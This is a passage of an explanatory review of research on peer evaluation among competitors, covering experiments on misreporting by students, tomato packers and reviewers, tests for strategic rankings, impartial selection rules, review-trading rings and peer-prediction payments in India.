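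Fear of punishment can't explain this restraint, since the reports were anonymous and there was no penalty. Some students presumably disliked lying, and some may have wanted to avoid looking like a cheat even to an experimenter who didn't know their names. Either motive would make a smaller lie easier to tell. A student who writes 11 instead of 12 can claim to have miscounted, but can't plausibly claim to have overlooked a full box.

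A false grade is easier to excuse than a false count, because two honest people can disagree about whether an address is legible. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expected students to distort grades more than counts, and had them address the envelopes by hand partly for this reason. Their estimates mostly support this prediction. In the peer-rated tournament, students graded an equally productive rival about 0.19 lower than the postal worker did. The postal worker's average grade was about 0.76, so this lowered the rival's grade by about a quarter. Students undercounted the same rival's output by only about a tenth of an envelope, which is indistinguishable from zero.

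Students undercounted mainly when a rival had produced more than they had. The researchers estimate that students reported a rival's lead of four envelopes as about three. The undercounting surprised the researchers, since students could have lowered the rival's grade instead. It makes sense if lower grades alone were not enough to overtake someone who was well ahead.

### How expected misreports reduced effort

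When only the experimenter's ratings counted toward the bonus, students finished 14.78 envelopes, compared with 13.65 under the piece rate, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.06). When peers' ratings counted as well, output fell to 12.30, significantly lower than under either the piece rate or the bonus based only on the experimenter's ratings, and quality also declined.

Students rated each other only after the work was finished, so the misreports themselves cannot have discouraged them. They must have expected to be underrated or disliked the arrangement for some other reason. Students who expect to be underrated expect less reward for their effort. If each of the seven peers takes a fifth off a student's score, the student earns only about 82 cents for an additional envelope that should earn a dollar. The most productive students can expect worse, because their rivals have the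 strongest reason to undercount them.

In a survey at the end of the session, the researchers asked students whether they had expected others to report their output correctly. In the peer-rated tournament, 60% said yes, compared with 89% overall, which implies that nearly everyone in the other versions said yes. Students who expected accurate reports produced 4.7 more quality-adjusted envelopes than those who did not. After adjusting for this expectation, the researchers no longer found lower output in the peer-rated tournament than under the piece rate. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that output fell because students expected others to misreport it.

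The survey is weaker evidence for this than the timing of the ratings. Judging from the percentages, only about 18 of the 160 students doubted their peers, and about 16 of those were in the peer-rated tournament. The estimate therefore comes mostly from comparing these 16 students with 24 others in that tournament. The students also answered the survey after working and rating each other, so someone who had done careless work, or who had just underrated seven rivals, might have been more inclined to say she had expected unfair treatment.

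Students who expected their rivals to count accurately undercounted those rivals' output by about 0.9 envelopes less than other students did. The researchers interpret this as reciprocity, with people reporting honestly on those they expect to be honest. But the result may also arise because people who lie assume that everyone else does.

### Wider pay gaps among tomato packers

Carpenter and colleagues compared one bonus with no bonus, so their experiment can't show whether a larger prize leads to more lying. In a laboratory experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch (*Sabotage in Tournaments*, 2011) found that both effort and sabotage were higher when the gap between prizes was wider. Participants harmed rivals by deducting points, which didn't require them to say anything false. They did this less when the experimenters called it "sabotage", which suggests that people find it easier to hurt a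 rival when the act has a harmless name.

Dugar and Kamei tested how wider gaps affect false reports among experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal. The packers worked in groups of three, and each had three minutes to fill a basket with tomatoes. In the peer-rated version, assistants carried each basket to the other two members of the group, who graded the packing from 0 to 1 and then counted the tomatoes. The packer's score was the average count multiplied by the average grade. Packers knew the owner of a basket only by a registration number.

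The packer with the highest score won the larger prize, and the other two received the smaller one. The three pay schemes all distributed 1,400 rupees per group:

- Small gap: 600 rupees for the winner and 400 for each of the others
- Medium gap: 800 and 300
- Large gap: 1,000 and 200

Packers in the area earned roughly 400 to 600 rupees a day, so even the medium gap was worth about a day's pay. Each packer worked once under each of two schemes, with different partners, then chose one for a final round. The experimenters paid for one randomly selected round.

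An expert with 14 years in the trade also evaluated every basket. In some sessions, his ratings determined the winner. In the peer-rated sessions, the packers didn't know about him, and the researchers used his ratings to measure how much peers underrated each other. The table shows how far peers' average ratings fell below his.

| Schemes compared | Shortfall in counts | Shortfall in grades |
|---|---|---|
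| Small and medium gap | 3% and 7% | 11% and 23% |
| Small and large gap | 1% and 4% | 7% and 29% |
| Medium and large gap | 8% and 10% | 11% and 23% |

Packers underrated each other more under the wider gap in every comparison, although the increase in the last pair of counts was not statistically significant. The same packers became stricter when the prize was larger, which wouldn't be explained by some packers honestly having stricter standards than the expert. As with the envelopes, the underrating was much greater in grades than in counts.

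The size of the gap in rupees doesn't fully explain the results. Under the medium gap, peers took 23% off grades when the other scheme had the small gap, but only 11% when it had the large one. Packers may have judged a prize against the other scheme they worked under. The groups may also have differed by chance, since different people took part in each comparison.

The packers, too, took much less off their rivals' scores than the most profitable lie would have. Only two peers rated each basket, so a packer who reported zero for both the count and the grade would have cut a rival's score to a quarter of its true value, even if the other peer was honest. In these three comparisons, peers never lowered the average score by more than 32%. Even so, the ranking by peers differed from the expert's in roughly 30% to 40% of groups. Some of these differences would have arisen without any lies, because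 honest disagreements about quality can change the ranking when scores are close.

### Effects on the packers' own work

The field experiment also gives some evidence that workers make less effort when they expect rivals to give them low ratings regardless of quality. When the expert's ratings determined the winner, the packers' overall performance was 19% higher under the large gap than under the small one. When peers' ratings determined the winner, performance by the expert's measure was only 3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the large gap, packers filled their baskets with more tomatoes in both cases, but in the peer-rated sessions they packed them less carefully.

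The comparison of the medium and large gaps also suggests that fear of low grades discouraged packers. But when packers moved from the small to the medium gap, performance rose under peer rating and stayed the same under expert rating, which is the opposite of what that fear would predict. The peer-rated and expert-rated sessions also took place in different months and villages, so other differences between the packers may have affected the results. The comparisons between pay schemes are more reliable because the same people worked under both.

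### Which scheme the packers chose

The packers' choices of scheme for the final round depended heavily on who would judge their work.

| Choice offered | Chose the smaller gap, peers judging | Chose the smaller gap, expert judging |
|---|---|---|
| Small or medium gap | 43% | 1% |
| Small or large gap | 91% | 0% |
| Medium or large gap | 77% | 0% |

Almost every packer in the expert-rated sessions chose the larger gap, even though larger gaps are riskier and someone with a one-in-three chance of winning earns the same on average under all three schemes. Dugar and Kamei suggest that people value winning in itself. When peers judged, most packers avoided the large gap, although a slight majority still preferred the medium gap to the small one.

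A packer needs to be only slightly pessimistic to switch to the small gap. With an average chance of winning, she can expect 467 rupees under the small gap. The large gap pays less than that on average if her chance of winning is below one in three, and an honest packer who expects her rivals to lie has good reason to think it is.

The researchers therefore ran a further peer-rated treatment with 90 packers that made the scheme with the wide pay gap much more attractive. Under one scheme the winner received 450 rupees and the others 300. Under the other the winner received 1,250 and the others 250, so the losers received only 50 rupees less and the group's total pay was two-thirds higher. Peers' grades were 37% lower than the expert's under the more generous scheme, and 60% of the packers then chose the less generous one.

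This choice is hard to explain by money alone. Under the smaller prizes, an average packer could expect 350 rupees. She could have expected more under the larger prizes unless her chance of winning was below 10%. If everyone underrated everyone else equally, her chance would still have been one in three. Dugar and Kamei conclude that packers gave up money to avoid the psychological burden of being underrated.

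However, the packers had little direct evidence of how badly others had rated them, because after each round they learned whether they had won but not what scores their peers had given them. The researchers report that packers whom peers had underrated more under the wider gap were more likely to choose the narrower one. But their analysis combines peer-rated and expert-rated sessions. It sets underrating to zero for everyone in the expert-rated sessions, and nearly all of those packers chose the wider gap. The result may therefore reflect the difference between the two kinds of session more than how much peers had underrated each packer. How much a packer had underrated others did not predict whether they chose the wider gap, with its larger prize.

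## Reviewers who compete with the people they review

The students who counted each other's envelopes underrated their rivals far less than they could have. One possible reason is that they didn't want to be seen as cheats. *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2024) models this motive in contests where the contestants are also the judges, such as film directors voting on an award for directors, or researchers reviewing papers for journals in which they hope to publish.

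In one model, each contestant rates everyone, including himself, and the contestant with the highest total wins a prize. The reports stay secret, but everyone learns who won. The contestants know how good each person's work was, so they become suspicious of a surprising winner but not of the losers.

### A model of winning and shame

The model measures a player's cheating as the number of points by which he overstates his own quality plus the average number of points by which he understates each rival's. Taking one point off every rival improves his position exactly as much as giving himself one extra point.

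The prize is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A winner also suffers from what the others think of him:

utility of winning = 1 − θ × *c*

Here *c* is how much the others expect him to have cheated, and θ (theta) is how much he minds. If θ is 0.5 and the others expect him to have cheated by 1 point, winning is worth 0.5.

Suppose every player has some chance of winning. If winning were better than losing, a player would raise his own score until he was sure to win, which would bring him no additional shame because the others see only the result. If winning were worse, he would lower his score until he was sure to lose. In equilibrium, winning and losing must therefore be equally good, which means that *c* equals 1/θ for every player. The others' expectations must also be correct, so every player must cheat by that amount on average. If everyone trusted a player, he could cheat and win without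 shame, so he would have no reason to stay honest.

An example with two players, whose qualities are 6 and 4, shows why the better one still wins more often. Let θ be 0.5, so that each must cheat by 2 points on average. If both are honest, each of the two reports gives the better player 6 points and the weaker player 4, for totals of 12 and 8. Suppose a player who cheats raises his own score just enough to bring his total to 16. The better player has to add 4 points and the weaker one 8, so the better player cheats half of the time and the weaker one a quarter of the time. If both cheat, they tie and the winner is chosen at random. The better player then wins about 81% of the time.

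A weak point in this reasoning is that the rival in the 2024 model expects the weaker player to have added only 2 points, his average, even when he wins. The weaker player can win only by cheating, so a rival who knows both qualities should conclude from his victory that he added 8. The winner's shame would then be 0.5 × 8 = 4, far more than the prize is worth, and he would rather lose. In an earlier version, *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (2023), rivals do draw such conclusions, but weaker players still cheat because their rivals are never entirely sure what happened.

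That uncertainty is also why ambiguity about quality leads to more cheating. When work is hard to judge, a surprising winner may simply have overrated himself in good faith. The 2023 version represents this doubt by a number ε (epsilon) between 0 and 1. If a weaker player cheats with probability *p* and then wins, the others put the chance that he cheated at

(1 − ε)*p* / [(1 − ε)*p* + ε]

Suppose he must add 8 points to win and θ is 0.25. If the others were certain he cheated, his shame would be 2, twice the value of the prize. Winning and losing are therefore equally good for him when they think there is a 50% chance he cheated. He can cheat 11% of the time before their suspicion reaches that level if ε is 0.1, and 25% of the time if ε is 0.2.

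The 2024 version makes the same prediction with a different formula. As printed, that formula does not reduce to the basic model when ε is zero, although the paper says it does, so the earlier version is more reliable on this point. The 2024 version adds that more cheating need not produce worse winners, because each player can keep the same chance of winning if all of them exaggerate by more but no more often.

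### Uses for a sheet of paper

At the University of Gothenburg, 140 people in groups of five had three minutes to think of unusual uses for a piece of paper. The winner in each group received 500 Swedish kronor (about $50) and the others received 50 kronor. Participants learned how the experimenters would choose the winner only after they had finished. They then read all five answer sheets, including their own, and rated the originality of each from 0 to 10. At the end they were told the winner's ID number but not the individual ratings.

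The researchers also calculated an objective score for each sheet, based on the number of valid ideas, their variety, and how rarely people in an earlier experiment had mentioned them. Before rating, half of the participants learned that everyone in the group would see these scores at the end. The scores did not affect who won, but they made an undeserved victory easier to recognise.

Purely selfish participants would all have given themselves 10 and everyone else 0, leaving each group in a five-way tie with the prize going to someone at random. Only 8 of the 140 participants rated this way. On average, participants gave themselves 7.14 points and the others 4.32. Unbiased judges would have produced equal averages, since both figures cover the same answer sheets. But people can honestly think too highly of their own ideas, so some of the gap may not be misreporting.

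| Objective rank in the group | Share who won |
|---|---|
| Best | 38% |
| Second | 30% |
| Third | 19% |
| Fourth | 11% |
| Lowest | 0% |

Better players won more often, as the model predicts, and the best won about twice as often as they would have in a lottery. The 2024 version reports that each step up in rank raised the chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points. The 2023 version does not state this figure, but it lists the same shares of winners, and a straight line fitted to them has that slope. The trend is clearer than the differences between neighbouring ranks. In the 2023 version's tests, the best players' lead over the second- and third-ranked could easily have been due to chance.

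The prediction that everyone has some chance of winning received less support, because the lowest-ranked players never won. But with only 28 groups, this is weak evidence against the prediction. If those players had a 5% chance of winning each contest, they would still lose all 28 about a quarter of the time.

The data supported another prediction less well than Dufwenberg and colleagues suggested in 2023. Their model implied that better players cheat more often but by smaller amounts. When they compared participants' ratings with the objective scores, the top-ranked players appeared to cheat both less often and by smaller amounts. The comparison is also unreliable because it subtracts a player's objective score from his self-rating. A strong player will therefore seem to exaggerate less than a weak one even if both give themselves 7 and everyone else 4. The 2024 version omits this test.

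The evidence on ambiguity is inconclusive. Participants who expected to see the objective scores cheated somewhat less, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.252), and a comparison of medians fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The 2023 version treats this as confirmation that ambiguity increases cheating. The 2024 version instead tests whether the objective scores helped the best player win, and concludes that the experiment was too small to tell. Its published estimates imply that the top-ranked player won in 6 of 14 groups with the scores and in 5 of 14 without them.

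The experiment provides stronger support for the model's prediction about who wins than for the motive behind it. Participants knew the winner only as a number and never learned which people in the room were in their group, so a winner who had cheated would have faced little embarrassment. A simple dislike of lying would explain the restraint at least as well.

### Artists who judge each other's pictures

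Everyone in Gothenburg competed for a prize, so the experiment can't show how the same people would have rated each other without one. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports an experiment that varied the competition. Its 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions, much as researchers submit papers to journals. In each round, every participant also scored three images by others from 0 to 10. Reviewers and creators didn't know each other's identities. Images with high scores went on display and earned money for their creators.

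In one condition, each displayed image earned a fixed sum. In the other, the successful creators split the reward. For example, if four creators share 12, each receives 3, but if one is kept out, the other three receive 4 each. In that condition, a reviewer who had submitted an image to the same exhibition therefore had a reason to give a rival a low score.

Balietti describes the results for a general audience in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. Some reviewers deliberately marked down images that competed with their own, and reviewers agreed with each other less. Competition also led participants to produce more varied and innovative images, which may be harder to judge consistently, so some of the disagreement could be honest. But variety alone would not make reviewers harsher towards their direct competitors.

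The researchers collected 23,627 online ratings from 620 outsiders to find out whether the reviews had selected the right images. Reviewers rejected more work under competition, but the displayed images were no better on average because many of the additional rejections were of good work. With fixed rewards, reviewers accepted more weak images. Accepting weak images might be the preferable mistake for an exhibition with unlimited space, since it can show them without turning away good ones.

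### Real grants and promotions

Rivals also appear to score each other harshly when real grants are at stake, though other explanations are harder to rule out here. *Community review* analyses funding rounds run by JOGL, an open-science organisation, in which 65% of reviewers had applied with competing projects. These applicants gave significantly lower scores than other reviewers. They also knew less about the projects, partly because later rounds required every applicant to review at least three, and less expert reviewers tended to give lower scores. But the correlation between expertise and scores was only 0.1, so expertise probably explains little of the gap. Reviewers who had not applied may also have been unusually generous, for instance if they volunteered because they liked the projects.

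The differences between reviewers had a limited effect on the final rankings, perhaps because applicants marked all their rivals down by similar amounts, which would lower the scores without changing the order. Marking down only some rivals distorts the rankings more. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of contests in which participants judge each other, cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which employees lowered their coworkers' grades when competing for promotion.

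A reviewer can also disguise such deductions by raising other scores. If she takes two points off a strong rival and gives two to a weak one, her average stays the same, so organisers who look only for unusually harsh reviewers will miss her.

### Testing for strategic reviews

*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a statistical test for this kind of manipulation. It applies when reviewers rank the papers they receive instead of scoring them, so nobody can put every rival last. An organiser then combines the rankings into a final order, for example by giving each paper points for its place in each ranking.

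A reviewer who wants to improve her own paper's position has to consider which other papers are close to it in quality. Suppose her paper has a quality of 10 and she must rank papers with qualities of 16, 12, 7 and 2. An honest ranking is 16, 12, 7, 2. A clever dishonest one is 2, 16, 7, 12. It puts her closest competitors last and gives the high places to papers too far from hers in quality for the ranking to change which finishes ahead.

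The test first measures how much each reviewer's ranking helped her own paper. It takes the paper's actual final position and subtracts the average position it would have reached if she had ranked the papers at random. The test statistic is the sum of these differences across all reviewers. Since first place is position 1, a negative sum means that reviewers' rankings helped their own papers overall.

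An honest ranking can help the reviewer who gave it by chance, so the organiser needs a baseline for comparison. He randomly reassigns the papers among the reviewers as if they had written them, never giving a reviewer a paper that she reviewed, and recalculates the total. He repeats this many times. An honest reviewer would have given the same ranking whichever paper she had written, so if all the reviewers are honest, the true total should be similar to the reshuffled ones. If it is lower than nearly all of them, some reviewers probably took their own papers into account. The organiser can set the test's maximum false-alarm rate, usually at 5%.

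This guarantee assumes that organisers assign papers at random and that a reviewer's honest mistakes are unrelated to the paper she wrote. Many courses where students grade each other meet the first assumption, but conferences usually don't, because they send reviewers papers close to their own work. The second may fail if people who write good papers are also better judges, although the test did not raise too many false alarms when the researchers simulated that case.

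To see how people manipulate rankings, Stelmakh and colleagues asked 55 students at Carnegie Mellon University to play a game with 20 positions. Each student learned the value of their own imaginary paper and of four others, then ranked those four. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings, so the game shows how people cheat, not how often they would. The students played the first four rounds against honest computer players and the fifth against each other.

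In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. Another 37% put their closest competitors last. By the fourth round, after feedback and a hint, 96% put their closest competitors last. Olckers and Walsh suggest that complicated rules might discourage manipulation because people struggle to find the best lie. These students found it within a few rounds, but real reviewers rarely learn how their rankings affected the result.

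The researchers then tested how often they could detect the manipulation, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%.

| Round | With honest rankings for comparison | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

The first column assumes that the organiser also has trustworthy rankings, such as an instructor's own grades. The test can then judge each reviewer's ranking as if she were the only cheat. Without trustworthy rankings, it has to measure her success against the other students' false rankings. The test detects only lies that succeed, and her lie, which was designed to work against honest rivals, often fails against dishonest ones. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low rate in the fifth round to an unlucky assignment of papers. In simulations with many random assignments, the test with honest rankings also worked for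 that round's strategies.

The test is therefore weakest where organisers have no outside information, and that lack is often why they asked rivals to review. It also cannot identify individual cheats, because it adds up the evidence from all reviewers. Its main use is to help organisers decide whether manipulation is serious enough to justify changing the rules.

### Selection rules that remove the reason to lie

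An organiser can reduce the incentive to lie by lowering the stakes. Balietti suggests giving scientists long-term funding, so that less depends on any one review. An organiser can also use an impartial mechanism, in which participants' reports cannot change their own chances of winning. The participants may be employees, researchers or language models that grade one another. Olckers and Walsh find that most of the theoretical work concerns impartial mechanisms, rather than audits that punish false reports or rewards for truthful ones.

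The most common design divides the candidates into groups that judge only each other. Suppose six people apply for two grants.

| Candidate | True quality |
|---|---|
| Ana | 95 |
| Ben | 90 |
| Carla | 80 |
| Dev | 70 |
| Eva | 60 |
| Farid | 50 |

The organiser draws two groups of three at random. Each group ranks the members of the other, and the top-ranked candidate in each group wins a grant. Say Ana, Dev and Eva are in the first group, and Ben, Carla and Farid are in the second. If everyone is honest, Ana and Ben win.

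Ben has nothing to gain by slandering Ana. His ranking affects only which member of her group wins, and whether he wins depends on how Ana, Dev and Eva rank him. This depends on the organiser having fixed the number of winners per group in advance. If both grants could go to the same group, Ben might give everyone in Ana's group a bad report to leave more money for his own.

A drawback of grouping is that the best candidates may land in the same group. If Ana and Ben are together, only one of them can win, and the second grant goes to somebody weaker.

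| How the best candidates fall | Chance | Winners | Combined quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben in different groups | 60% | Ana and Ben | 185 |
| Ana and Ben together, Carla in the other group | 30% | Ana and Carla | 175 |
| Ana, Ben and Carla together | 10% | Ana and Dev | 165 |

On average, the winners' combined quality is 180, compared with 185 for the two best candidates. In this example an honest panel loses less than 3%, which may be acceptable if rivals would otherwise lie a lot. The loss would be larger if Ana and Ben were far better than the rest. The rule also leaves each candidate with three rankings instead of five, and the lost information matters when reviewers make honest errors.

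Other impartial rules can reduce the loss but not always remove it. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) considers contests in which people nominate each other for one prize. No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner will have, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most popular candidate.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only candidates, and they nominate each other. At least one of them, say Ben, wins at most half the time. If Ben then withdraws his nomination of Ana, an impartial rule can't change his own chance of winning. He still wins at most half the time, even though he is now the only candidate with a nomination.

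The limits are stricter for rules that use no randomness. According to *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023), a deterministic impartial rule that must always pick a set number of winners cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result. For example, a rule that divides people into fixed groups and counts only nominations from other groups will ignore every nomination if everyone supports somebody in their own group.

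Organisers can do better if they don't insist on an exact number of winners. In *PeerNomination*, Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020) present an impartial rule that lets the number of winners vary and needs no fixed groups. In their tests, it was more accurate than earlier ones. Olckers and Walsh classify it as a threshold rule, under which a candidate wins with enough support from their reviewers. A reviewer can't improve her own chances by keeping a rival below the threshold, because the rival's success doesn't use up a place. This may be impractical for a committee with money for exactly two grants.

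Conferences face a further difficulty because researchers write papers together and often submit several. If Ana has a paper in each group, her reviews of one group can help her own paper there. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) uses a map of such conflicts to design how papers are assigned and how reviews are combined, with only mild assumptions about the map. It also points out that preventing manipulation is not enough. A conference could remove any incentive to lie by giving every paper an arbitrary score, but it would then learn nothing from the reviews.

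Other causes of bad reports remain under an impartial rule. Olckers and Walsh note that most models assume people care only about their own success, but favouritism towards friends and relatives is common. Stelmakh and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers make less effort under impartial rules. And if competition alone makes people harsher, as the envelope experiment tentatively suggested, some reviewers will underrate their rivals even when they gain nothing by it.

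### Trading favourable reviews

Impartial rules protect against a participant who acts alone, but two participants in different groups can still help each other. Suppose the draw puts Ana, Ben and Eva in one group and Carla, Dev and Farid in the other. Each reviewer's ranking gives 2 points to the first candidate, 1 to the second and none to the last. With honest rankings, Ana beats Ben 6 points to 3, and Carla beats Dev by the same margin.

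Ben and Dev then make a deal. Dev ranks Ben first, Eva second and Ana last, which leaves Ana and Ben with 4 points each. Ben does the same for Dev, who ties with Carla. If ties are broken at random, the deal raises each one's chance of winning from zero to 50%.

Neither man's report directly changed his own result, so the rule is still impartial. Each man gave his report in exchange for the other's. The deal can easily fail if the rankings are secret, because once Dev has done his part, Ben loses nothing by ranking honestly. But people who expect to review each other again have a reason to keep their word.

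*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) describes messages on WhatsApp, Telegram and X in which reviewers for machine learning conferences openly look for partners to trade high scores with. These conferences let reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, and software uses the bids to assign papers. Two partners bid on each other's submissions, and whoever receives the other's paper gives it a high score. The messages don't show how many of these trades go through. The largest conferences can hardly check for such deals by hand. NeurIPS, for example, received about 2,400 submissions a decade ago and more than 21,000 in its latest round.

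Reviewers in these trades lie in each other's favour, even though they are competing for places at the conference. A reviewer who praises a partner's weak paper helps one competitor and in return gets a better chance against all the others. Authors outside the arrangement lose out, even if nobody says anything false about them.

Small fields make partners easier to find. The US National Science Foundation tried sorting grant proposals by subfield into groups of 25 to 40 and having the applicants review each other. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) warns that a large enough circle of applicants could target one subfield, promote each other's proposals and take over its funding. Dividing applicants into groups at random would make it harder to know in advance who will review whom, but it would also send some proposals to people who know less about the subject. Conferences that ignored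 reviewers' bids for papers would face a similar trade-off, since reviewers write better reviews of papers they asked for. Advertising for partners is also risky, however, and some of the people who answered the messages mentioned that someone might report them.

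## Neighbours who rank each other for cash grants

Reviewers who trade favours are hard to expose partly because nobody knows for certain how good the reviewed work was. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked small business owners in India which of their neighbours would profit most from a cash grant. They then gave out the grants by lottery and tracked everyone's earnings, so they could check whether the owners had picked the right people.

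The 1,345 participants lived in crowded neighbourhoods on the edge of Amravati, a city in Maharashtra. In a 2020 working paper, also called *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth describe them as mostly tailors, grocers, food sellers and hairdressers, with average profits of about 4,500 rupees a month. The researchers put them into 274 groups of about five close neighbours. Group members knew each other well, and two-thirds of participants had at least one relative or close friend in their group.

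Each group came to a local hall, where every member sat behind a screen with a surveyor and ranked everyone in the group, including themselves. The first important question was who would gain the most monthly profit from a grant of 6,000 rupees ($100). Other questions covered income, profits and possessions. At the end, about a third of the participants won a grant.

### What the neighbours knew

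The grant raised the average winner's monthly household income by about 560 rupees, a return of 9.4% a month. For people whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third, the estimated return was 24% to 30%. In the 2020 version, the researchers could not rule out a return of zero for the other two-thirds.

The 9.4% average is for household income, and its margin of error includes zero. The average for business profits is 11.4%, which is distinguishable from zero. All these figures rely on what people told surveyors about their earnings, so they would be too high if winning a grant made people exaggerate more.

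Individual neighbours did not know very much about who would gain most from a grant. In groups of five, a person whom four neighbours ranked one point higher on average gained about 670 rupees more a month from the grant, while one point from a single neighbour predicted only about 90 rupees more (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2021, *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*). The 2020 version reported that groups could name their best-informed member, whose answers were 50% more accurate than other people's, but the appendix analysis shows no such difference.

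A lender could also choose borrowers by recorded facts, such as their education, past profits and score on a memory test. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the researchers' code and found that the published article had compared these facts with neighbours' rankings incorrectly, because one table used predictions for the wrong outcomes. Hussam and colleagues published a corrigendum in August 2023. The table below gives the corrected estimates of the monthly return for the top third chosen by each method.

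| Information used to choose the top third | Return in household income | Return in business profits |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' rankings | 30% | 24% |
| Recorded facts | 40% | 26% |
| Both | 47% | 38% |

In the original table, neighbours' rankings appeared to predict income better than recorded facts did. After the correction, recorded facts are the better predictor if a lender can use only one source. Adding the rankings still improves the choice, although the improvement is not statistically significant for income in rupees. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary for policymakers, gives the uncorrected figures of 13.6% for recorded facts alone and 38% for recorded facts and rankings together.

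Masetto and Ubfal reproduced the other results, and got similar results when they treated extreme values differently or divided people into quarters instead of thirds. They used the same data, so they showed that the analysis is sound but did not test whether neighbours elsewhere would know as much. They also found that the rankings identified the most promising men somewhat better than the most promising women.

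### What changed when rankings could affect the lottery

Participants ranked each other's likely returns before anyone had suggested that their answers could matter. The 24% to 30% figure therefore reflects how useful neighbours' information is when they have little reason to lie.

The researchers then told half of the groups that, for each of the next four questions, the person with the highest average rank would receive extra lottery tickets. Everyone started with 20 tickets. The other groups still believed their answers were only for research. To measure accuracy, Hussam and colleagues compared the rankings with what each person had told surveyors before the exercise about their own income, profits and possessions.

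Neighbours' rankings were less accurate when tickets were at stake. A person ranked 10 percentiles higher by a neighbour was actually 1.65 percentiles higher on average without stakes, but only 1.10 higher with them, a drop of a third. When the researchers averaged all the reports about a person, accuracy fell by 27%, though the evidence for this is borderline. The loss was 24% to 35% in the 2020 version and 30% to 34% according to J-PAL, depending on the method of ranking and analysis.

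Accuracy fell by similar amounts whether reporters ranked people in a strict order or said which fifth of the community each person belonged to. The researchers had wondered whether a strict order would be harder to manipulate, since a reporter cannot put everyone first.

In 2020 they estimated that losing a third of the rankings' accuracy would reduce the top third's return from 26% to 17.3% a month. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it reduces the whole return by a third. Even worthless rankings would select people with an average return, so misreporting can reduce only the excess over the average. If that excess shrank by a third, the published figures imply a monthly return of about 20% measured by profits, or 23% measured by income.

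### Whom the reporters favoured

Every participant held tickets in the same lottery as the people they ranked, so a selfish reporter had reason to rank others low. But a reporter might also rank a cousin high to help the cousin win. Hussam and colleagues tested for this second kind of lie by checking whether people ranked relatives and close friends higher. They identified friends by asking the rest of the group. The table shows how much higher these ranks were, on a five-point scale, when people reported in private and were not paid for accuracy.

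| Person ranked | No tickets at stake | Tickets at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0.47 points higher | 0.32 points higher |
| Close friend | 0.34 points higher | 0.06 points higher |

Reporters favoured relatives whether or not anything depended on the rankings, but favoured friends only when nothing did. Some of these higher rankings could be honest, since people may know more good things about those close to them. J-PAL writes that people distorted their rankings towards family and friends when stakes were high. But if stakes had increased favouritism, the gaps between these groups and other people should have grown, and the gap for friends clearly shrank.

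Most of the lost accuracy must therefore have another cause. Reporters who wanted to win might have marked down whoever looked likely to come first, as the envelope stuffers marked down productive rivals. This would make the rankings less accurate without favouring any particular friend. Reporters who wanted the extra tickets to go to the poorest neighbour would have the same effect on the rankings, and the published estimates cannot separate the two motives.

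Masetto and Ubfal repeated the analysis separately for men and women. Men clearly favoured relatives, while the evidence that women did so was weaker and not statistically significant. Both men and women favoured close friends.

### Public reporting and payments for truthfulness

The researchers tested two remedies. In half of the groups, members sat in a circle after each question with their answers in front of them, supposedly so that the coordinator could write them down. They knew beforehand that their neighbours would see their rankings. This might make them more honest, to protect their reputation, or it might lead them to favour a relative who was watching.

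Half of the groups, spread across every combination of the other conditions, also received payments for truthful answers. Surveyors told these groups that people who reported what they truly believed would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. The other groups received a fixed sum.

The researchers published two analyses of how these measures affected the accuracy of reports about others, and the results differ.

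| Measure | Analysis | No tickets at stake | Tickets at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 2020 version | Accuracy about doubled | No significant change |
| Public reporting | Appendix | No change | No change |
| Payments | 2020 version | Accuracy about doubled | Accuracy about doubled |
| Payments | Appendix | No change | Up by about two-thirds, not significant |

The 2020 version compares groups that had only public reporting or only payments with groups that had neither. The appendix averages each measure's effect over groups with and without the other measure. The results differ partly because public reporting and payments together did less than the sum of their separate effects. Payments are the more promising remedy when something is at stake, but J-PAL's figure of "over 100 percent" has a margin of error nearly as large as the estimated improvement.

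When no tickets were at stake, public reporting removed nearly all of the extra rank that reporters gave to relatives, and payments removed most of the extra rank they gave to close friends. With tickets at stake, neither measure had a detectable effect on favouritism. In the 2020 analysis, they also did not make people more accurate about themselves.

### How peer prediction rewards the truth

The researchers could have paid people for predictions that later proved right. But a reporter would have had to wait for the money, and nobody can observe what a particular winner would have earned without the grant. They used peer prediction instead, a payment scheme that scores each report against other people's reports, with no access to the truth. The simplest version would pay people for agreeing, but that would encourage them to repeat the popular opinion. The version used in Amravati, the Robust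 Bayesian Truth Serum, asks two questions:

- What is your own opinion?
- What share of the others will hold it?

Suppose Ana, Carla and Dev each say whether Ben's business is strong or weak, and predict the chance that another reporter will say "strong". A prediction *y* (a number from 0 to 1) earns a score that depends on what the other reporter then says:

- If the other reporter says "strong": score = 2*y* − *y*²
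- If the other reporter says "weak": score = 1 − *y*²

This formula gives people the highest average score when they state the chance they really believe. If Ana believes there is a 68% chance, she can expect 0.782 points for predicting 68%, 0.750 for predicting 50% and 0.734 for predicting 90%.

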